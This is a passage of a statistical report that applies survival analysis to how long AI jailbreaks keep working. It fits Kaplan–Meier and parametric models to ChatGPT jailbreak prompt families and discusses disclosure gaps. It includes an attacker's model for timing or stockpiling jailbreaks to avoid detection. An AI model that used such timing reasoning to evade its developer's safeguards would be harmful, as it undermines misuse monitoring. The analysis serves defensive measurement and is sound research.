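# Survival analysis of jailbreak lifetimes when dates are missing

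## Jailbreak lifetimes and the dates that go missing

A jailbreak is a technique that makes an AI model give help its developer meant to block. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on how attackers time their attacks, counts both single prompts and programs that divide a harmful task among several AI agents as jailbreaks. Universal jailbreaks work across a wide variety of harmful requests. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, defines a nonuniversal jailbreak as one that works for only one or a few prompts.

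A jailbreak's lifetime runs from its first use against a deployed model until the developer detects it or it stops working. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that estimates such durations. Medical statisticians apply it to the time from diagnosis to death, and engineers to the time until a machine fails. Their data are usually incomplete, because some patients are still alive when the study closes and some machines break between inspections. Jailbreak data have the same gaps, and often the date of first use is also missing because only the attacker knows it.

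Lifetimes matter because developers do not expect to prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic wrote of its Claude Fable 5 model that it suspects no provider can currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects new ways of evading safeguards to emerge while a model is in use. A developer can still limit how long each jailbreak keeps working, which limits how much misuse it allows. If a jailbreak worked for 30 days and its users together could send at most 20 harmful requests a day, they sent at most 600.

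Duration also matters apart from the count. In May 2025 Anthropic described the people it had in mind when it designed its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It expected them to need "dozens of queries over extended periods of time (weeks if not months)". A jailbreak that stops working after three days would interrupt such a project, while one that lasts three months could allow them to finish it. The ceiling holds only if the analyst measures from first use. Starting from the day the jailbreak appears on a public forum leaves out the earlier days and gives a number that is too low.

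### Four dates

Four dates mark the life of a jailbreak. *First use* is the date someone first used it against a deployed model. *First sighting* is the earliest date on which a record, such as a forum post or a saved web page, shows it. *Detection* is the date the developer learns of it. *Patch* is the date from which it no longer works on the model in question.

First sighting always falls on or after first use, but the other dates can come in almost any order. A developer's own monitoring may catch a jailbreak before any public record of it exists, or people may discuss it publicly for years before the developer notices. The patch normally follows detection, but a developer can also end a jailbreak without ever learning of it, when a better misuse classifier (a second model that screens requests and answers) or a new model version happens to block it.

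Attackers know when they started, and anyone who archives a forum can establish a first sighting. Developers keep detection dates in internal files, and outsiders can date a patch only by retrying the jailbreak at intervals. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how little of this information reaches the public. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers for some jailbreak reports but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper e-mailed a report of a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, and received only an automated reply. The detection date for that case is hard to determine. If nobody opened the message, the developer had learned nothing from it, and the date of the e-mail is only the earliest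 day on which this report could have informed the developer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish the time-to-fix for each model. No such series is publicly available, so analysts have to estimate jailbreak lifetimes from incomplete records. Their estimates also depend on whether they measure to the date of detection or the date of the patch. An analyst who wants an upper bound on misuse needs the time to patch, because users can keep using a jailbreak after the developer learns of it. Time to detection measures how well the developer monitors its own model.

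### The survival function and the hazard

Let T be the lifetime of a jailbreak in days. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T exceeds t. It starts at 1 and never increases. For example, S(30) = 0.55 means that 55% of jailbreaks last longer than 30 days.

Suppose 100 jailbreaks start together, 40 are still working on day 50, and two of those stop working that day. The density f(t) is the rate of endings as a share of all the jailbreaks that started, here 2/100, or 0.02 per day. The hazard h(t) is the rate of endings as a share of the jailbreaks still working, here 2/40, or 0.05 per day. So h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where S(t) is the share still working. The hazard is a rate with no upper limit, and 0.05 per day equals about 18 per year. For this reason, Allison (2016) cautions in the course materials *Survival Analysis* against reading it as a probability.

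The hazard and the survival function carry the same information. Because f(t) is the speed at which S(t) falls, the hazard is the slope of the logarithm of S(t) with its sign reversed, and lecture notes from McGill University turn this round to recover the curve:

h(t) = −d log S(t)/dt, and therefore S(t) = exp(−∫ h(u) du), with the integral running from 0 to t.

S(t) depends on the total hazard accumulated by day t. If the hazard is 0.05 per day for the first ten days and 0.01 per day afterwards, the total by day 10 is 0.5, so S(10) = exp(−0.5) = 0.61. By day 30 the total is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so S(30) = exp(−0.7) = 0.50. Of every 100 such jailbreaks, 39 end in the first ten days and 11 in the next twenty.

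### Six records

An invented study shows what missing dates do to a lifetime. The developer releases a model on 1 March and the study closes on 31 August. To keep one clock for all the records, suppose that the developer patches every jailbreak on the day it detects it, so that detection and patch coincide. (Real developers take longer, and an analysis of real data has to choose one of the two ends and keep to it.)

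| Record | What the dates show | Lifetime | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First use 10 March; detection 9 April | 30 days | Exact |
| 2 | First use 2 June; still undetected on 31 August | More than 90 days | Right-censored |
| 3 | First use 1 April; still working at a check on 21 April, failing at the next check on 11 May | More than 20 and at most 40 days | Interval-censored |
| 4 | First use 5 May; already failing at the first check on 15 May | At most 10 days | Left-censored |
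| 5 | First sighting 10 May; detection 30 May; first use unknown, but no earlier than the release on 1 March | Between 20 and 90 days | Interval-censored |
| 6 | First use 20 March; nobody ever noticed it | None on file | Truncated |

The developer had not detected the jailbreak in record 2, so someone else must have known about it for it to be in the data, perhaps a researcher who reads the forum where its users meet. Its full lifetime is unknown, but it is longer than 90 days.

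Korley (2025) warns in *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* that replacing an interval like record 3's with a single number, either the midpoint of 30 days or the 40 days at which the check first failed, can severely bias the estimated curve. Treating the failed check as the date of the patch, for instance, gives every interval-censored lifetime its longest possible value. The inspection schedule sets the interval's width, so only more frequent checks can narrow it.

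Record 6 is in the table only because the table is invented. In a real study the row would not exist, and nobody would know it was missing. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of data on extreme old age, distinguishes truncation, which determines which observations are available, from censoring, which reduces the information in them. Record 2 is censored, so the analyst knows that the jailbreak exists and has partial information about its lifetime, whereas record 6 is truncated and the analyst would have neither.

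Missing records bias the results here because whether a record is missing depends on the jailbreak's lifetime. Losing a random tenth of the files would make the study smaller but its curve no less accurate on average. Record 6, however, is missing because it had still gone unnoticed after 164 days, on 31 August. A dataset compiled from the developer's list of detected cases leaves out the jailbreaks that last longest, a bias measured on software vulnerabilities in a later section. Jenkins (2005), in *Survival Analysis*, lecture notes for economists, calls this right truncation. Short lifetimes can be left out too. A study that began on 1 June by collecting every jailbreak then in working order would miss record 4, which had lasted ten days at most. Jenkins calls this left truncation.

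### An unknown start and the word "left-censored"

Record 5 lacks its starting date, and many people would call it left-censored. Jenkins explains that the term has two meanings. Social scientists mostly use it for a spell whose start nobody observed. Biostatisticians use it for a case in which the event had already happened by the time someone looked, as in record 4. Usage doesn't always follow discipline, though. *Censoring in Clinical Trials*, a medical review, calls a patient left censored if the patient was already at risk before joining the study. Allison says the social scientists' cases are really a form of right-censoring.

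The dates in record 5 show why. The date of first use is left-censored because it is known only to be on or before 10 May. But the lifetime T is the detection date minus the date of first use, so an earlier first use means a longer lifetime. The jailbreak was alive from 10 May or earlier until 30 May, so T is at least 20 days. An unknown start therefore gives a lower bound on the lifetime, just as an unknown end does.

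Nobody could have used the jailbreak against the model before its release on 1 March, so T is at most 90 days and the record becomes interval-censored, from 20 to 90 days. This upper bound holds only if T is measured for one particular model. Some jailbreaks carry over from one model to the next, so the release date of the latest model doesn't limit the age of the technique itself.

Both the start and end dates of a record can be uncertain. If the developer had not disclosed the detection date in record 5, and outsiders had found only that the jailbreak worked on 25 May and failed on 4 June, both dates would be known only to within a window. The record would then be doubly interval-censored, and the jailbreak's lifetime could be anything from 15 to 95 days.

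### The likelihood

The likelihood of a survival curve is the probability of the records actually collected, computed as if that curve were the true one. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve for which this probability is largest. Each record contributes one factor, and Korley lists the four forms it can take:

- An exact lifetime t contributes the density f(t).
- A lifetime known only to exceed L contributes S(L).
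- A lifetime between L and R contributes S(L) − S(R), the share of jailbreaks that outlast L but not R.
- A lifetime of at most R contributes 1 − S(R).

The third form contains the second and the fourth. With no upper limit, S(R) is zero and S(L) remains; with L = 0, S(L) is 1 and the term becomes 1 − S(R). If the records are independent of one another, the likelihood is the product of the terms, and for the five records that a real study could hold it is

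f(30) × S(90) × [S(20) − S(40)] × [1 − S(10)] × [S(20) − S(90)].

The assumption that records are independent could fail, because one patch may stop many prompts at once. The next section therefore groups similar prompts into families before counting.

Finding the best curve takes a shape for S(t) or a method that does without one, and later sections try both. The simplest shape, a constant hazard, is enough to show how the terms behave. With a hazard of 0.02 per day the five factors are 0.011, 0.165, 0.221, 0.181 and 0.505, and their product is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. A hazard of 0.01 gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and a hazard of 0.03 gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The maximum lies very close to 0.02, which corresponds to a half-life of 35 days. Entering the same records differently moves the answer a good deal:

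| How the analyst enters the records | Best-fitting constant hazard, per day | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| All five as in the table of records | 0.020 | 35 days |
| Record 5 without the release date, as "at least 20 days" | 0.017 | 40 days |
| Record 5 as left-censored, "at most 20 days" | 0.025 | 28 days |
| Record 2 left out because it has no end date | 0.038 | 18 days |

Five records are too few to support any conclusion about jailbreaks, and a sample this small exaggerates the effect of any one of them. But the errors described here would have the same direction in a larger sample. Leaving out the jailbreak that nobody had detected removes the strongest evidence of long lifetimes, and here it halves the estimated half-life. Taking the label "left-censored" literally for record 5 implies that its lifetime was under 20 days, when it was actually longer.

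The term for record 5 also assumes that the jailbreak was equally likely to start on any day from 1 March to 10 May. Its end date is known exactly but its start date is not, so its exact contribution is an average of the density f over the possible starting days, weighted by how likely each day is. With equal weights, that average is proportional to S(20) − S(90). If people try hardest to break a model in the week after its release, early starts, and therefore longer lifetimes, should get more weight.

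Truncation changes the likelihood in another way. Record 6 has no term, because nobody knows that it exists. The analyst divides the term for each record in the data by that record's probability of being included. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook for actuaries, gives f(x)/F(C) for a lifetime x that enters the data only if it is shorter than C, where F(C) = 1 − S(C), and f(x)/S(C) for one that enters only if it is longer than C. Suppose the study had included only jailbreaks detected by 31 August. Record 1, first used on 10 March, had 174 days to be detected, so its term would be f(30)/[1 − S(174)]. With a hazard of 0.02 per day, the divisor is 0.97 and the correction hardly matters. With a hazard of 0.002 per day, the divisor is 0.29 and the term more than triples.

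The correction is also fragile because it depends on the shape of a curve in a region with no data. *Estimation of reinforced urn processes under left-truncation and right-censoring*, a paper on a Bayesian estimator, makes the related point that a truncated observation carries less information than a censored one, and that a heavily truncated sample can differ greatly from the population it came from.

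### Independent censoring

The four terms are valid only if censoring is independent, meaning that jailbreaks cut off at time t face the same later risk as those still under observation. In Allison's formulation, the fact that a case drops out at time t must give no information about its hazard at t. A weaker assumption often suffices. *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (2026) requires the censoring time to be independent of the lifetime only among cases with the same recorded characteristics.

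Some censoring meets the condition almost by design. The study in the table closes on 31 August, a date fixed in advance and unrelated to the state of any jailbreak. But the jailbreaks that a closing date censors at the youngest ages are those that started last. If the developer's monitoring improved over the summer, these late starters face a higher hazard than the early ones did at the same age, and the condition fails.

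Most jailbreaks leave the record less neatly, for reasons related to why they end. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that use makes a jailbreak easier to discover and patch. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, or at least limiting their use, until more capable models arrive. This is conjecture, and the essay offers no data on such groups. A jailbreak that nobody has used has no lifetime yet, because lifetimes are counted from first use. Jailbreaks that are used sparingly cause more trouble, because they draw little attention from either the developer or the researchers who keep the records.

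An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Half of a set of jailbreaks are used heavily and have a hazard of 0.04 per day, and the other half are used sparingly and have a hazard of 0.01. On day 30 the sparing users move to a private channel, and the researchers lose sight of their jailbreaks. The estimate is correct up to that day, when 52 percent of all the jailbreaks are still alive. Of the heavily used ones alive on day 30, which the researchers can still follow, 30 percent survive the next 30 days. An estimator that assumes independent censoring applies this 30 percent to all the survivors and puts S(60) at 16 percent, when the true figure is 32 percent.

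If the researchers had recorded which jailbreaks were used sparingly, they could have estimated a separate survival curve for each group, and censoring would be independent within each group. They would still know nothing about the sparingly used group after day 30 unless they assumed that its hazard stays constant.

Non-disclosure agreements bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Suppose an outside researcher follows a jailbreak through its finder's posts, and on day 45 the finder reports it to a bounty program and stops posting because of the agreement. The public record then ends on the day of detection. An analyst who sees only the silence records a right-censored lifetime of "at least 45 days" when the true value is exactly 45. Because the censored cases are the ones that have just ended, the estimated lifetimes are too long.

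Nobody can tell from the dates alone which of the two errors is larger. Allison notes that the data cannot help to decide whether the assumption holds, because testing it would require the later history of the censored cases. Jenkins's remedy is to model the lifetimes and the censoring jointly, which for jailbreaks would require some account of when attackers hide and when finders sign agreements. Where no such account exists, Allison recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst assumes that the censored cases face, for example, half or twice the hazard of the others, refits the curve, and reports how far it moves.

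## Eleven families of ChatGPT jailbreak prompts and the Kaplan–Meier estimate

During ChatGPT's first year, its users traded jailbreak prompts fairly openly on forums and websites. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a collection system they named JailbreakHub to gather 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the time, so the prompts' lifetimes are not a guide to current models. They are useful here because the paper gives a first and a last sighting for each of the eleven largest groups of prompts.

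Larger collections have appeared since, but most lack the dates needed to calculate a lifetime. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, combined 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources into a dataset with columns for text, source and tactic, but not date. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) mined 5,700 clusters of jailbreak tactics from users' real conversations with chatbots to compose new test attacks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compares the complexity of jailbreaks over time, but not their lifetimes. *PrompTrend* (2025) comes closer. Its system continuously collects jailbreaks from online communities and records where each one first appeared (on Discord in 42.9 percent of cases). Shen and colleagues planned to update JailbreakHub twice a year, but an April 2026 copy of their repository, *In-The-Wild Jailbreak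 Prompts on LLMs*, still lists only the snapshots of May and December 2023.

A newer study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), did measure persistence, for a related attack in which someone plants instructions for AI systems in a web page. It took pages that contained such instructions in October 2025 and searched the Internet Archive for copies from about 3, 6 and 12 months earlier. The sample excludes pages whose owners had removed the instructions before October 2025, so it is left-truncated, in Jenkins's sense, and over-represents long-lived injections.

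### Collecting and grouping the prompts

JailbreakHub collected prompts from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open-source datasets. On Reddit and Discord, the researchers mostly relied on users' tags to find jailbreaks, then reviewed the extracted prompts by hand. In the first round of the study, three people labelled random samples of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 regular ones and agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement).

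Data collection ended on 30 November 2023 for Reddit and on 25 December for Discord. The data from JailbreakChat, a jailbreak website, stop after May, although *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that the site was active from early 2023 to 2024. The open-source datasets have no dates.

People copy jailbreak prompts and edit them, so the 1,405 prompts represent far fewer separate jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts by Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, and converted the result into a similarity score. They linked two prompts if the score exceeded 0.5, which kept 0.457 percent of the possible links, or about 4,500 out of nearly a million pairs. The Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them, then found 131 groups. Shen and colleagues call these groups "communities",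 but this report uses "families" to avoid confusion with the communities of people who post the prompts.

The table lists the eleven largest families in order of duration, with all dates in 2023. Duration is the time from a family's first sighting to its last, regardless of any detection or patch in between.

| Family | First sighting | Last sighting | Days | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtualization | 28 February | 7 May | 68 | Ended |
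| Exception | 16 August | 17 December | 123 | Right-censored |
| Anarchy | 3 April | 9 September | 159 | Ended |
| Guidelines | 16 February | 6 September | 202 | Ended |
| Narrative | 28 May | 18 December | 204 | Right-censored |
| Opposite | 8 January | 20 August | 224 | Ended |
| Start Prompt | 10 February | 20 October | 252 | Ended |
| Fictional | 9 March | 29 November | 265 | Right-censored |
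| Toxic | 11 March | 7 December | 271 | Right-censored |
| Basic | 8 January | 11 October | 276 | Ended |
| Advanced | 8 February | 15 November | 280 | Right-censored |

All eleven published durations match their dates. An earlier edition of the same study, with data up to 7 May 2023, mistakenly swaps two of the durations. It lists Anarchy, which spans 3 to 27 April, at 56 days and Guidelines, which spans 16 February to 13 April, at 24 days.

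The last column is not in the paper. It lists a family as right-censored if its last sighting was on or after 15 November, because collection was about to end and the family's next post might have come a week later. It lists families last seen before that date as ended.

### The Kaplan–Meier product

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published their estimator in 1958. It builds a survival curve from exact and right-censored lifetimes without assuming its shape.

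Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the days on which families ended, in increasing order. Just before day tᵢ, nᵢ families are still under observation, and dᵢ of them end on that day. A family that outlasts t₂ must first outlast t₁ and then get past t₂ as well, so S(t₂) is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Repeating the argument for each day gives

S(t) = ∏ (1 − hᵢ), with the product running over all tᵢ ≤ t,

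where hᵢ is the chance that a family still alive just before tᵢ ends on that day.

The likelihood supplies the values of hᵢ. A family that ended on tᵢ contributes hᵢ, multiplied by 1 − h for every earlier ending day that it survived. A censored family contributes only the factors 1 − h for the days it survived. Collecting everything that involves tᵢ leaves

hᵢ^dᵢ × (1 − hᵢ)^(nᵢ − dᵢ).

The slope of the logarithm of this expression is dᵢ/hᵢ − (nᵢ − dᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ), which is zero when hᵢ = dᵢ/nᵢ. The best estimate of the chance of ending on a given day is therefore the share of the families under observation that did end, and the estimator is

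S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), again over all tᵢ ≤ t.

Censored families add no factor to the Kaplan–Meier product, but they count in nᵢ for as long as they are under observation.

On day 68 the Virtualization family ended while all eleven were under observation, so the curve falls to 10/11, or 0.909. The Exception family left observation on day 123 without ending. Nine families remained when Anarchy ended on day 159, and the curve falls to 0.909 × 8/9 = 0.808. The rest follow in the same way:

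| Day | Under observation | Factor | S(t) | Standard error | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 11 | 10/11 | 0.909 | 0.087 | 0.51 to 0.99 |
| 159 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.808 | 0.122 | 0.42 to 0.95 |
| 202 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.707 | 0.143 | 0.34 to 0.90 |
| 224 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.589 | 0.160 | 0.23 to 0.82 |
| 252 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.471 | 0.166 | 0.15 to 0.74 |
| 276 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.236 | 0.186 | 0.01 to 0.61 |

The median is the first day on which the curve is at or below one half, which is day 252. Keeping only the six families that ended gives a median of 213 days, and keeping all eleven but treating each family's last sighting as its end gives 224. Both figures are too low because four of the five censored families had already passed 200 days when the record stopped.

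The last step of the curve is the least reliable because only two families were left on day 276, so a single ending cut the curve in half. No family was under observation after day 280, and the curve stops at 0.236.

### Greenwood's variance

The standard errors in the table come from a formula that Major Greenwood, a British epidemiologist, published in 1926 in a report on how long cancer lasts. Each dᵢ/nᵢ is a proportion out of nᵢ cases, so its variance is about hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)/nᵢ, as for the share of heads in nᵢ tosses of a biased coin. Products are awkward to handle, but the logarithm of S(t) is a sum of the terms log(1 − hᵢ). A small change in hᵢ changes log(1 − hᵢ) by 1/(1 − hᵢ) times as much, so the variance of each term is

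hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)/nᵢ × 1/(1 − hᵢ)² = dᵢ / [nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)].

Adding the terms gives the variance of log S(t), and multiplying by S(t)² converts it back to the scale of S(t):

Var S(t) ≈ S(t)² × Σ dᵢ / [nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)].

At day 252 the sum is 1/110 + 1/72 + 1/56 + 1/30 + 1/20 = 0.124. Its square root is 0.352, and 0.352 × 0.471 gives a standard error of 0.166.

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable in samples this small. At day 68 its upper limit would be 1.08, which is impossible for a survival probability. To avoid this, the limits in the table are calculated for log(−log S), which can take any value, and then converted back. The lower limit is S^A and the upper limit is S^(1/A), where A = exp(1.96 × σ / |log S|) and σ is the square root of Greenwood's sum. At day 252, A is 2.51 and the limits are 0.15 and 0.74.

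Each pair of limits applies only to its own day, and a band that had to contain the whole curve at once would be even wider. The limits also give an interval for the median, made up of the days on which one half lies between them. The lower limit first drops below one half on day 159 and the upper limit never does, so the median could be as short as 159 days, and the data place no upper bound on it.

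### Moving the cut-off

The cut-off of 15 November is a judgment about how long a silence has to last before it counts as an end. Different judgments give different medians:

| Rule | Ended | Censored | S(180) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every family as ended | 11 | 0 | 0.727 | 224 days |
| Censor from 1 December | 8 | 3 | 0.808 | 252 days |
| Censor from 15 November | 6 | 5 | 0.808 | 252 days |
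| Censor from 15 October | 5 | 6 | 0.808 | 276 days |
| Censor from 1 October | 4 | 7 | 0.808 | Not reached |

The earlier edition offers a rough test of how long a family should be silent before an analyst counts it as ended. It lists eight of the same families, four of which were last seen between 10 and 24 days before collection closed on 7 May. Counting those four as ended would have been wrong, because the December edition gives them last sightings from 20 August to 7 December. The researchers regrouped the prompts for the later edition, so some prompts may have changed families. Under the November rule, the two families closest to the cutoff, Start Prompt and Basic, had been silent for 66 and 75 days when the Discord collection closed. These silences are several times longer than the four in May, but another post could still have ended them.

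The end date of the Virtualization family is doubtful for a different reason. Its last sighting was on 7 May, the day the researchers visited two of the prompt websites in the first round, and three other families have the same last-sighting date in the earlier edition. Four families are unlikely to have received their latest post on the same day by chance. The prompts were probably still on display when the researchers looked, in which case nobody saw the family end. Censoring the family at 68 days raises S(180) to 0.889 and moves the median to 276 days.

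The rule also biases the curve upward, whatever date is chosen. Between 15 November and the close, families can add days under observation but cannot end. A family seen on 17 December is counted as surviving until then, but a family last seen on 20 November could not have been counted as ended. The cleaner method is to end observation of all families on 15 November and use later sightings only to confirm which were still alive that day. The censored lifetimes then become 91, 171, 249, 251 and 280 days. The curve at day 252 falls from 0.471 to 0.385, while the median stays at 252.

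In every version, the later part of the curve depends on families that first appeared between January and April. The only two that appeared after April, Narrative and Exception, are both censored. If newer families had shorter lives, this sample would contain almost no sign of it.

### When the curve never reaches one half

With the October cut-off, the curve flattens out at 0.589, so there is no median. An analyst can instead report survival at fixed times. Here S(180) is 0.808, with limits of 0.42 and 0.95, for all four cut-offs from 1 October to 1 December. The analyst should choose the times before looking at the curve, to avoid picking a day that suits the argument.

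*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) reports a Kaplan–Meier curve for a public repository of detection rules, which raise an alert when a computer's logs show suspicious activity. When a rule produces too many false alarms, an analyst adds an exclusion that silences it in certain circumstances. Over nine years, people added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Most exclusions had therefore not ended, and the paper estimates that 86.7 percent were still in force after three years. It contrasts this with an earlier study's median restoration time of 114.5 hours, which covers only rule revisions that someone later reversed, just as the 213 days above cover only families that ended.

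The other remedy is the restricted mean survival time. The mean of a lifetime equals the area under its survival curve, but a curve that stops above zero has a tail of unknown area. The restricted mean stops at a chosen horizon τ:

RMST(τ) = ∫ S(u) du, from 0 to τ.

This is the average number of days a family lasts when each family can count for at most τ days. For a Kaplan–Meier curve the area is a row of rectangles. With the November cut-off and a horizon of 280 days, the sum is

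68 × 1 + 91 × 0.909 + 43 × 0.808 + 22 × 0.707 + 28 × 0.589 + 24 × 0.471 + 4 × 0.236 = 230 days.

The standard error, calculated with an extension of Greenwood's argument, is 20 days, which gives a 95 percent interval of 191 to 269 days. The plain average of the eleven durations, which treats the censored families as ended, is 211 days.

The restricted mean is more stable than the median. Under the October rule it is 234 days, only four more than before, while the median can no longer be estimated. An average also suits the ceiling on misuse described earlier, because the number of harmful requests grows with the average time a jailbreak works, not the median. But the restricted mean depends on the horizon τ, so two restricted means are comparable only if they use the same τ. That τ cannot be later than the last day on which any family was under observation.

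### What a last sighting measures

All these numbers measure how long a family of prompts circulated where researchers could see it. The time to detection could be much shorter, because the prompts were on public websites, in large subreddits and in Discord servers that anyone could find through a search site, and OpenAI could have read them on the first day. Shen and colleagues also reported their findings to OpenAI and three other developers. OpenAI had detected the prompts in that report by the day it read the report, but the paper does not give the report's date.

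The last sighting is also a poor substitute for the patch date. Most prompts from the large families failed on the version of GPT-3.5 dated 6 November 2023, a result that a later section uses to estimate patch dates, but five of the eleven families have sightings on or after 15 November. Their users may have turned to other models or kept sharing prompts that no longer worked. The last sighting can also come before the patch, because people stop posting a prompt when it becomes old news, when everyone who wants it has it, or when they would rather keep it quiet. On Discord, some users explicitly asked others not to take Anarchy prompts to public platforms, so a lack of later sightings on the open web is weak evidence that such a family had stopped working.

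Measuring from first use instead of first sighting could only lengthen the durations in the table. The recorded end can fall before or after the patch, so the observed span is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the time from first use to patch.

A family also groups an original prompt with the edited copies that followed it, and people may have made the copies because the original had stopped working. A family could circulate for 276 days without any one of its prompts working for more than a few weeks. Families may be the right unit for a developer who wants to know how long a general approach stays in use, but they are the wrong unit for measuring how quickly a particular patch arrived.

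### Size and similarity

The eleven families are the largest of 131, and Shen and colleagues report that they lasted 208 days on average, against 42 for the smaller families. (The published durations of the eleven average 211 days, but the difference is too small to matter here.) The average over all 131 is about 56 days. The Kaplan–Meier curve therefore applies to families that grew large, and its median of 252 days would badly overstate the duration of a typical family.

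However, part of the gap arises because duration is measured from a family's first post to its last, which misses more of a small family's life. If a family's k posts fall at random over its true life of L days, the expected time from first post to last is L × (k − 1)/(k + 1). On average, that time covers 96 percent of the life of a family with 50 posts, 80 percent with nine posts (the size of Virtualization in the earlier edition), and a third with two. Two posts from a family that lived 126 days would be 42 days apart on average, and a single post has a duration of zero whatever the jailbreak's real lifetime. Small families may well have shorter lives, but the difference between 42 and 208 days overstates how much shorter.

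Greenwood's formula assumes that the families' endings are independent, which may not hold even after prompts are grouped, because the same people can write prompts for more than one family. The paper identifies 28 user accounts that kept improving jailbreak prompts over more than 100 days. If endings cluster, eleven families provide less information than eleven independent cases would, and the confidence limits in the table are too narrow.

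The families also depend on the similarity threshold, which Shen and colleagues set at 0.5 after inspecting the distribution of similarity scores. At that threshold, they compared four grouping algorithms, which produced between 127 and 140 families. They preferred Louvain because it had the highest modularity, a score for how far the links inside groups exceed what chance would produce. A different threshold would change the durations directly. A lower one would link more prompts and merge families. Basic, Start Prompt and Virtualization are plausible candidates for a merger because all three have the name DAN among their characteristic words. Together they would form one family that ran for 285 days, from 8 January to 20 October. It would include the 68-day family, so the sample would shrink to nine and the median would rise from 252 to 285 days with no new posts. A higher threshold would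 break long-lived families into shorter ones.

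## A half-life for jailbreaks and the parametric models behind it

The Kaplan–Meier curve for the eleven families ends on day 280, when the last of them left observation. An attacker who wants to know whether a jailbreak will still work on next year's model needs a longer curve, as does a developer who wants the average lifetime, which depends heavily on the longest-lived cases. Parametric models provide one by describing S(t) with a formula that has one or two unknown numbers, which the analyst chooses to fit the records best. Beyond the last record, the curve depends entirely on the formula.

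### When to use a jailbreak

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* uses the simplest of these formulas. It considers an attacker who has found a strong jailbreak and can either use it now or save it for a more capable model. If the attacker waits, the provider may improve its misuse classifiers, another group may find and report the same jailbreak, or the next model may resist it. The essay assumes that, every H months, these risks together halve the chance that the jailbreak still works. (The essay uses h for the half-life, but h already stands for the hazard here.) The lifetime is that of a jailbreak technique, which may carry over from one AI model to the next, and it ends when the technique stops working.

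While the attacker waits, models improve. The author measures this with the doubling time τ of the length of task that AI systems can complete, which METR, an evaluation organisation, tracks. The essay puts it at roughly 4.3 months. Each doubling is assumed to add one unit of value to the attacker, so a jailbreak that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting Δ months is the chance that the jailbreak still works multiplied by what it is then worth:

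U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/H) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Waiting another month pays as long as the value grows by a larger percentage than the chance of survival shrinks. The value grows at the relative rate (1/τ)/(1 + Δ/τ), which simplifies to 1/(τ + Δ) and declines as Δ increases. The chance of survival shrinks at the constant rate ln 2/H, which is the hazard. The two rates are equal when τ + Δ = H/ln 2, so the best delay is

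Δ* = H/ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative.

With a constant hazard, a jailbreak with half-life H has an average lifetime of H/ln 2. The attacker should therefore wait for that average lifetime minus one doubling time, τ. If τ is 4.3 months, any jailbreak with a half-life under 3.0 months is best used immediately. The author's footnote cites a median lifetime of about five years for secret software exploits, and a jailbreak with that half-life would be worth saving for almost seven years.

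The result assumes that value grows linearly, and the author concedes that growth could be slower or faster. If value levelled off after one doubling, no attacker would wait longer than 4.3 months. If it doubled every τ months, U would equal 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/H), and an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than τ would never use it, because waiting another month would always increase U.

### Three survival formulas

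The constant half-life corresponds to the exponential model, which has one unknown, the hazard λ:

S(t) = exp(−λt), h(t) = λ.

If jailbreak lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, their half-life is ln 2/λ and their mean is 1/λ. Under this model, a jailbreak that has already worked for a year is as likely to last another month as one that appeared this morning.

The Weibull model adds a shape parameter β to a scale parameter η:

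S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β), h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1).

The hazard rises with age if β is above 1 and falls if β is below 1. With β = 1 the model is exponential again. Lidestri and Rowe (2022), in *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, found both rising and falling hazards when they fitted Weibull curves to flaws in operating systems and the Chrome browser. For the time from a flaw's creation to its patch, they found β = 1.26, so the hazard is about 50 percent higher at five years than at one. For the time from public disclosure to patch, among flaws that vendors patched only after disclosure, they found β = 0.70 and η = 42 days, so the hazard is about 5 percent per day on the first day and 1.3 percent on day 100. Vendors who intend to fix a disclosed flaw mostly do so quickly, and the remaining flaws tend to stay unpatched for a long time.

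In the log-normal model the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Writing z for (ln t − μ)/σ, and φ and Φ for the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve,

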